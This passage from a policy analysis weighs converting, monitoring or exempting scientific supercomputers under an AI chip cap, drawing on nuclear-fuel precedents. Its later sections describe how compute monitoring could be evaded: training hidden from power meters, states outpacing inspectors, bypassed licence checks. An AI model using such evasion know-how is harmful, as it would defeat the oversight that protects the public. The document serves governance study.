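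It would also have to convince chipmakers that the new limit would last. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) described the 2023 rule as a warning to companies against developing high-performance chips for China, because the rules would eventually cover those chips too. Washington may have wanted that effect on sales to China, but the same uncertainty would discourage a company from spending years on a chip for laboratories.

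### Export policy since the H20

American policy has changed several times since then. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 as well, and in July it said it would grant them. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further. Officials would now consider sales to China case by case for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 trillion bytes a second, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The conditions included third-party testing and a 50% cap on sales.

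The new limits allow Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* calls the H200 almost six times as powerful as the H20.

China then restricted the imports itself, to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. A supplier evidently has less control over customers whose government would rather develop its own product, as Iran's did with reactor fuel.

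The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers access to chips over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that officials want to stop customers from avoiding the export limits by using data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million units of total processing performance (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

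In four years, officials have tried to distinguish chips by link speed, arithmetic speed, density and memory bandwidth, and they have now added a limit on the total computing power a customer can use. The 20% line for uranium, by contrast, has lasted over seventy years. The chip rules changed partly because two administrations wanted different things from trade with China. But the link test failed for technical reasons, and the agency abandoned it after only a year.

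### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, gamers could hardly find a new graphics card because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners earned coins by performing a particular calculation as many times as possible, and graphics cards were good at it. That February, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected the calculation and ran it at roughly half speed, while games ran normally. Nvidia also introduced a separate line of mining processors called CMP, and in May it extended the limiter to newly made versions of other popular cards.

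Despite the limiter, some owners were mining at full speed within weeks of the first card's release, and by May 2022 miners could do so on every card in the limited range. Nvidia had enforced the limit through driver software, firmware (software stored on the card) and checks in the chip, but had left the circuits used for mining intact.

The limiter's effect on sales is hard to isolate. Cards stayed scarce and sold well above their list prices throughout 2021, although they might have been even scarcer without it. Nvidia's gaming revenue rose 61% to about $12.5 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, and the company could not say how much of that came from miners. Card prices fell in 2022 along with the value of the coins. In September Ethereum stopped using this kind of mining, which helped gamers more than the limiter had.

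The separate mining line, which depended on demand from one group of buyers, did not last long either. Its sales reached $266 million in the quarter ending 1 August 2021 and fell to $24 million two quarters later.

The most useful lesson for chip policy is that it matters where the limit sits. Software that recognises training and slows it down would be cheap to add and would leave the rest of the chip unchanged, but a well-funded developer would have far more to gain from removing it than any miner had. The software would also have to recognise new training methods as they appeared, without slowing scientific codes that looked similar.

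A manufacturer can instead disable circuits permanently at the factory, as Nvidia did with much of the H20. There is no well-documented case of a customer restoring them. The strongest limit is to leave the circuits out of the design. Nvidia has used both methods to limit double-precision arithmetic in its gaming cards. In 2013 it sold the GTX 780 with the same basic chip as its scientific K20 card but about a seventh of the double-precision speed. Its later gaming chips have very few double-precision units, so their owners have nothing to unlock. These cards show that a company can limit one kind of arithmetic in a product for many years, at least when it profits from selling that arithmetic separately.

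### Double precision in newer accelerators

The mainstream market is moving away from training-limited hardware. The table shows the peak speeds stated by the makers, in trillions of operations per second. Where a chip has two ways of doing double-precision arithmetic, the table gives the faster one.

| Accelerator | Year | Double precision | 16-bit | 16-bit speed as a multiple of double precision |
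|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 7.8 | 125 | 16 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | 16 |
| AMD MI250X | 2021 | 95.7 | 383 | 4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| AMD MI300A | 2023 | 123 | 981 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 37 | 2,250 | 61 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 1.25 | 2,250 | 1,800 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 78.6 | 2,500 | 32 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 33 | 4,000 | 121 |

Until 2022, the double-precision speed of Nvidia's chips kept pace with their 16-bit speed. It has fallen since then, and the B300 is about as fast in double precision as the chips Nvidia cut down for China. Rubin restores some of that speed, so Nvidia has not given up on scientific customers, but Rubin still has half the H100's double-precision speed and four times its 16-bit speed.

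Nvidia's solution for scientists is emulation, which builds double-precision results from many low-precision ones. The best-known method, the Ozaki scheme, cuts the significant bits of each double-precision number into slices of about seven bits. It then multiplies matrices of slices on the fast 8-bit units and adds the results with the right weights. With eight slices per number, multiplying every pair would take 64 matrix multiplications, but the smallest products barely affect the result, so 36 are usually enough.

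An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Lockwood. Dividing by 36 gives 55 trillion emulated operations a second, slightly fewer than the chip can do directly. The same calculation for a B200 gives about 125 trillion, more than three times its direct speed. Nvidia advertises 200 trillion for Rubin. These are upper limits, because slicing and adding take time, and matrices that mix very large and very small numbers need more slices.

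Emulation mainly helps with dense matrix multiplication, and it needs the low-precision units that a conversion programme would remove. If chemists and materials scientists rewrite their codes around emulation over the next few years, they will become dependent on AI accelerators, and moving them to other chips will cost more.

AMD has instead split its newest range. Its MI455X is for AI and has very little double precision, while the related MI430X keeps strong double precision in hardware. Oak Ridge has chosen the MI430X for Discovery, Frontier's successor, and so has the consortium building the French supercomputer Alice Recoque. This is encouraging evidence that a large company will still make a special version for laboratories. But AMD also sells the MI430X for AI, with fast low-precision units, so it would not satisfy a cap.

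Other centres are buying ordinary AI hardware. Berkeley's Doudna machine will use Rubin chips, and Argonne plans to build Solstice with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Laboratories want these chips partly for AI research, so the purchases do not prove that they lacked alternatives for simulation.

### Paying for a separate scientific chip

NEC's Vector Engine, a Japanese accelerator for weather models and similar codes, is probably the closest product to training-limited hardware that has been sold. The 2022 version moves 2.45 trillion bytes a second to and from memory, nearly three-quarters of the H100's rate. It has no low-precision matrix units, and its fastest arithmetic, at 32 bits, reaches about 10 trillion operations a second, or 1% of the H100's 16-bit speed. Germany's weather service has used earlier versions. Engineers evidently know how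 to build such a chip, but NEC has not announced a successor, which suggests that the obstacle is commercial.

AI customers now pay for most accelerator development, and scientists benefit from it. Companies with AI customers can spread the cost of designing a chip and writing its software over millions of units. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of older chips to China in a single quarter, enough to pay for four machines like El Capitan, which cost about $600 million.

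A separate scientific line would have far fewer. Suppose a new chip costs $500 million to develop, which is within the usual range of industry estimates for an advanced design. El Capitan has about 44,500 accelerators.

| Chips sold | Development cost per chip |
|---|---|
| 44,500 (one El Capitan) | $11,200 |
| 178,000 (four El Capitans) | $2,800 |
| 1,000,000 (H20 production over nine months) | $500 |

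If only one such machine used the chip, development would nearly double the machine's price. If four used it, development would add around a fifth to the price of each, which governments could probably afford if they agreed on one design. The reactor programme similarly looked for a single foil fuel for all its American high-performance reactors, and then had to wait for the most difficult reactor. Buyers of scientific chips would also have to pay for compilers and mathematical libraries, and pay again for each new generation.

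Japan has already done something similar, spending about 110 billion yen (roughly $1 billion) of government money to develop and build the Fugaku supercomputer, including a new processor. Fugaku served science very well, but Fujitsu found few other large customers for the processor. RIKEN's decision to use Nvidia GPUs in the next machine suggests that even a committed government finds it hard to sustain a separate line of processors.

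Adapting an existing accelerator would be cheaper. Nvidia produced the H20 within weeks of the 2023 rule by disabling parts of a chip it already made. A scientific version could in principle keep double precision and fast memory but lose the low-precision units. It is not publicly known whether current designs allow this. The H800 shows only that Nvidia could do the opposite, limiting double precision while keeping the low-precision units. The buyer would also pay for unused silicon, and the maker would give up the higher price an AI company would pay for the same chip with nothing disabled.

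A production cap would change that last calculation. Today every scientific chip competes with AI accelerators for factory space and scarce memory. If the law stopped manufacturers from making more accelerators, they would have spare capacity, and using it to make permitted chips for laboratories would be better than leaving it idle. Manufacturers would then, for the first time, have a commercial reason to make training-limited hardware, but also a reason to make it as good at training as inspectors would allow.

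## Policy texts: converting, monitoring or exempting scientific machines

The limit on a permitted chip's training performance would depend on the rules that inspectors had to enforce. No government has written such rules, but researchers have published several proposals for controlling AI chips, and most of them borrow from the way governments control uranium. The proposals compare chips to different parts of the nuclear system, and the choice of comparison greatly affects what would happen to a laboratory's supercomputer.

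### Chips as centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares uranium enrichment with AI training step by step. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and centrifuges enrich it to a low or high level. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long and expensive, and inspectors could in principle watch each step.

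Training therefore corresponds to enrichment. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, because it is where the processing happens, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. A highly capable model corresponds to highly enriched uranium.

A conversion programme for supercomputers would have to treat accelerators as the equivalent of uranium. If chips are more like centrifuges, a laboratory with thousands of accelerators resembles a university with its own enrichment plant. Governments mostly control enrichment plants through export restrictions and inspections, which leave the centrifuges able to make weapons-grade uranium. On this view, laboratories should expect monitoring rather than conversion. Chips are also more like centrifuges in that they keep working for years, while a reactor burns its fuel. But the centrifuge comparison, unlike the uranium one, doesn't account for chips that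 do the same science and differ greatly in how well they train AI, as those in Fugaku and El Capitan do.

The paper acknowledges where the analogy fails. Uranium is radioactive, so inspectors can detect it at a border and check its composition, but chips emit no radiation that would reveal them. This probably matters less for laboratories than for smugglers, since a large supercomputer is hard to hide and often appears in a public ranking. A more serious difference is that people can copy a trained model. Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has rarely been enough to build one, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can skip the training. Converting a reactor 40 years late still did some good, because the uranium could then leave the site. If somebody had already copied a dangerous model trained on a laboratory's machine, converting the machine would achieve very little.

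Sastry and colleagues also point out that enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than a capable AI model, and that today's nuclear rules developed piecemeal over decades, often after a crisis. They think chips might be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each kind of sensitive equipment that nuclear suppliers watch has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

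They recommend leaving non-AI computing out of any controls. They estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022. Such a rule would presumably exempt Fugaku but not El Capitan. Laboratories would then have a reason to give up accelerators, since that would free them from oversight. A conversion programme would need this kind of incentive, though the recommendation was not intended to create it.

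### Treaties modelled on nuclear controls

Haydn Belfield, one of the paper's authors, took the analogy further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), which proposes an international agency to set and check safety standards for frontier AI. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country could import large numbers of the newest chips only if the agency found that it met the standards.

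The proposal relies on the claim that buyers cannot stockpile chips. Each generation goes out of date within a few years or even months, so a company that loses access to new ones soon falls behind. This would give chip suppliers leverage over their customers similar to a uranium exporter's. The claim is convincing for companies competing at the frontier but weaker for a climate laboratory, which can run the same simulation on the same machine until the parts fail or the electricity costs too much. A cap would weaken the claim further, because accelerators would go out of date more slowly if nobody could make many better ones.

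Belfield also notes that the IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Scientific supercomputers might likewise be a good place to start inspecting chips, because most belong to public bodies and hold fewer trade secrets than an AI company's data centre. However, the machines at weapons laboratories would be among the hardest to inspect.

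In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres and watch the chips through tamper-evident cameras. The authors mainly want to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. They think a voluntary halt to AI development by the major powers is unrealistic.

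These texts compare the amount of computing used to train a model with the amount of fissile material in a bomb. But reactor conversion lowered the uranium's enrichment and usually increased its amount. An inspector who only counted kilograms would have thought conversion made matters worse. Similarly, a register that only counted chips would not show the benefit of moving a laboratory to hardware poorly suited to training AI models.

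Good accounting may not be enough either. In 1990, Iraq tried to recover HEU from its safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors could have reported the fuel missing, but they could not have stopped the government from taking it. If the fuel had been low-enriched, Iraq would have had to enrich it further.

### Objections to the nuclear model

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) was an early rejection of an IAEA for AI, on the grounds that AI and nuclear technology are too different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons for the same conclusion: AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, it has no scarce input that governments can withhold, and its strategic value rises gradually, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or does not. The article is about AI as a whole, and its three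 reasons are not equally strong objections to converting laboratories.

The breadth of AI's uses makes conversion difficult for only some scientists. A reactor operator could change fuel because an experiment needs neutrons, whichever grade of uranium they come from. Many people who run simulations could similarly change chips. But someone who trains a model to predict protein shapes needs the same capability that a cap would restrict, so no change of hardware could restrict that capability without also limiting their work.

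The argument about scarce inputs rests on the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and the likelihood that Chinese companies will eventually make equivalents. Russian sales of HEU caused a similar problem for the reactor programme. Still, a public laboratory is much easier to control than a smuggler, because it buys through open tenders with government money and could hardly use tens of thousands of illegal chips in a machine that its staff want to publish papers about. A foreign laboratory with its own national supplier is harder to control, as with LineShine.

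Because the strategic value of computing rises gradually with the amount, diverting small amounts is more tempting than it is with uranium. A developer with half the computing needed for a frontier model can still train a useful one, while a thief with half the uranium needed for a bomb can't build one. But losing one machine would also do less damage. The contrast between uranium and computing is less sharp than this suggests, because the difficulty of making a bomb rises smoothly as enrichment falls, and governments still drew a usable line at 20%.

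AI Frontiers recommends relying on standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications instead. That may be good advice for a government still deciding whether to restrict chips, but it does not help one that has already capped production and has to decide what its laboratories may buy.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, argues that building superintelligent AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full draft treaty to prevent this, led by the United States and China. They accept that neither country is ready to sign one.

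The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that DeepSeek-V3's training exceeded more than threefold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission.

The authors considered separating AI chips from other advanced chips but decided that there "isn't a bright line" between them, so they rely on total speed instead. Any connected set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents is a "covered chip cluster", which its owner must declare and open to inspection. Their examples include "every supercomputer". The definition of an AI chip also includes hardware designed for other purposes that people could effectively use for AI, so the treaty would still cover a large machine without accelerators. The double-precision machine in the earlier worked example would be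 at least 60 times over the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

They chose 16 because that many H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Most private individuals could not afford the chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, but universities could. MIRI's *Summary* says 16 H100-equivalents is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

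Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger centre, and their owners would then use them remotely. This would change little for most researchers, who already work remotely, but it might be very disruptive for a group whose computers process data straight from a microscope or telescope.

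Nobody would have to buy new hardware. Scher and colleagues think present chips lack the security features needed for reliable remote control, so inspectors need to know where the chips are and be able to visit them. They see destroying the existing stock as the alternative.

### What the draft allows scientists to do

The draft treaty explicitly permits and encourages AI research for applications such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, if the work does not advance general capabilities. The treaty's technical body could also authorise exceptions to the training limits for activities it considered safe, such as work on medical technology. Ordinary simulations would face no size limit because they are not training.

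Scientists training a model with more than 10^22 operations would have to submit all their code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. A group that invented a new kind of network for predicting protein structures might have to wait for the technical body to add it to the list before training it at scale. Hybrid programs would also raise questions. For example, if a climate model contains a small neural network, training that network counts as a training run, but running the rest of the model does not.

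The draft allows factories to keep making AI chips as long as inspectors track each one until it reaches a declared site. The treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, could limit the number made each year. The limit is meant to leave enough chips to replace ageing ones and allow "modest expansion for approved applications". A laboratory could hope to replace its machine with a similar one, but the draft does not reserve a share of production for science.

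The article on verification comes closest to conversion. The technical body could restrict chips' interconnections, speed, memory bandwidth or numerical precision to help inspectors tell permitted work from prohibited training. Restricting precision might mean locking the low-precision units in a laboratory's existing accelerators. Cryptocurrency miners defeated Nvidia's software limit, but they had the cards at home. With inspectors on site, a lock would only need to make tampering obvious. Locking would also be much quicker than designing a new chip, and inspectors could remove the lock for an approved AI project.

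Three other provisions would make true conversion harder, probably without the authors intending it:

- The draft restricts research on faster or more efficient AI chips. Its definition of an AI chip is so broad that a new processor for simulation might count as one.
- It suggests that inspectors recognise AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their matrix units. A good chip for simulation needs the same kind of memory.
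- It adds up computing capacity by total processing performance, which overstates the training ability of double-precision hardware. A cluster that could only do double-precision arithmetic would cross the line at about 4 petaflops. If the treaty counted raw operations, the cluster could reach about 16 petaflops.

### How the training limit affects the choice

The case for converting, monitoring or exempting scientific machines depends heavily on how much training a cap is meant to prevent. The table shows how long several machines would need to reach two possible limits. The first row uses the draft's own assumptions. The other rows assume that each machine does nothing else and averages 30% of its 16-bit speed, except that the second row uses double-precision speed.

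| Machine | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 200 years |
| Double-precision machine from the worked example | 39 days | 10.6 years |
| Fugaku | 18 days | 5 years |
| Perlmutter | 17 days | 4.7 years |
| LineShine | 3.5 days | Just under a year |
| El Capitan (low estimate of its speed) | 2.3 days | 8 months |
| Solstice, as planned, if all its chips are B200s | 4 hours | 17 days |

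Conversion makes a large difference if the limit is 10^26 operations, because the converted, double-precision machine would need a decade for a run that El Capitan could finish within a year. If the limit is 10^24, as in MIRI's draft, even the converted machine could exceed it in under six weeks. A limit that low would require monitoring large scientific machines whatever chips they contained.

### Three routes for a laboratory

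| Route | Burden on science | Risk of diversion | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the hardware | Small for many simulations, severe for groups that train models | Lower for each machine, but it grows as training methods improve | Four to six years if a suitable chip exists, and longer if not |
| Keep it under monitoring | Inspections, disclosure and delays, mostly for large training runs | Low while inspectors have access, high if they lose it | Months to begin, five years or more for built-in controls |
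| Exempt it | Almost none | High, and hard to detect | None |

The great advantage of conversion is that a machine would still train AI models slowly after inspectors had left, even if a government withdrew from a treaty or a director decided to ignore it. Foreign inspectors also would not have to watch what a weapons laboratory is calculating. However, conversion would hinder scientists who use AI, and no suitable chip is currently on sale for the largest machines.

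Monitoring preserves nearly all the science, including AI research, and could start with the staff and records that computing centres already have. On Perlmutter, a run of 10^22 operations would take about 30,000 GPU-hours, so the machine could complete at most about 180 such runs in a month, compared with the more than 135,000 jobs it handles. Auditors could ignore most of the small jobs if they added up each project's total to catch large runs split into pieces. A prohibited run of 10^24 operations would occupy the whole machine for 17 days, which would draw complaints from hundreds of other users.

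Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and found that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate or molecular simulation. Software that also tracks network traffic and chip activity has identified training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users trying to disguise their work. A scientific computing centre would be a good place to hide training from a power meter, because its legitimate jobs also run many chips hard for days. Inspectors would do better to check the job records and rerun a sample of the declared work, which the MIRI draft allows.

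Monitoring is weakest against the government that owns the machine. El Capitan could reach 10^24 operations in just over two days, so inspectors would have only that long to notice and react. The draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, so that the other members can try to make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence, but a government that intended to cheat might not give notice.

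The case for exemption is that scientific machines are a tiny part of the problem. El Capitan has about 0.1% of the world's AI computing by the low estimate, and inspecting hundreds of laboratories could distract officials from the companies that train frontier models. This argument is reasonable if the limit is 10^26 operations and machines are no larger than today's. The best reply comes from Scher and colleagues, who argue in a different context that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Solstice would have only about 1.5% of today's world total, yet it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 17 days.

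An exemption would also need a definition of a scientific machine. AI companies already describe much of what they do as research, and laboratories increasingly work with them. A company facing a cap would have a strong incentive to put its next cluster on a university campus to qualify for the exemption. The United States had similar trouble with its own exceptions for HEU, which were convenient domestically but hard to defend to other countries.

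Limiting the speed of links between chips might be a compromise between conversion and monitoring. One proposal would let chips communicate at full speed inside a small authorised group but at no more than a billion bytes a second outside it, about a fiftieth of the rate in DeepSeek's cluster. This would barely affect most of Perlmutter's jobs, because they run on a single node. But Ansari found no published calculation of a limit that would stop frontier training and still permit legitimate large-scale computing. Developers are also learning to train with much less communication, and some start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Such a limit could therefore slow the largest simulations for longer than it held back training.

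### Leverage over laboratories

Whichever route a government chose, it would need a way to make laboratories comply. An exporter of reactor fuel could apply pressure at every new shipment, but a chip supplier may wait four to six years for a laboratory's next purchase. In the meantime, the supplier can withhold spare parts and technical support, which would inconvenience the laboratory but not stop the machine at once.

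The chip sellers are also private companies, whereas the US government controlled the uranium it refused to export. Nvidia and AMD want to sell chips, so a government would have to order them to refuse a customer. Laboratories are small customers, however, so losing one would cost a chipmaker little. A cap could also put officials in the uranium exporter's position, because someone would have to decide who got the limited supply. MIRI's draft requires 14 days' notice and official approval before anyone moves AI chips, so a laboratory would need a permit for its next supercomputer, much as a reactor needed one for its next load of fuel.

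Chips that need regular permission to keep running would be a closer counterpart to refuelling. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that each chip should periodically obtain a cryptographic signature and shut down without one. Ansari describes another design, in which a chip whose licence has expired falls to 1% of its normal speed. Licensing would give the responsible authority more power than any uranium exporter had, since it could stop a machine within days. But this would halt weather forecasts as well as AI training, and many governments would refuse to give a foreign authority that power over their national laboratories. A determined state could also try to bypass the licence check, whereas it could not run a reactor with an empty core.

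Ansari cites estimates that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, most of the supercomputers running when a cap began would be out of service.

Taking back old chips would be harder than taking back spent fuel, because chips have resale value. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million in 2025, and a cap would probably raise their second-hand value, because AI companies could no longer buy as many new ones as they wanted. A laboratory short of money might be tempted to sell. The MIRI draft would treat broken and surplus chips as working ones until officials certified their destruction, which would prevent resale but give the laboratory nothing in return.

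Paid replacement has the clearest precedent, in the conversion of American university reactors. When a laboratory was due to buy a new machine, the government could pay the extra cost of training-limited hardware and the cost of adapting the laboratory's software. Replacing machines early would cost far more, but waiting would leave the existing accelerators in place for up to six years, and they would need monitoring throughout.
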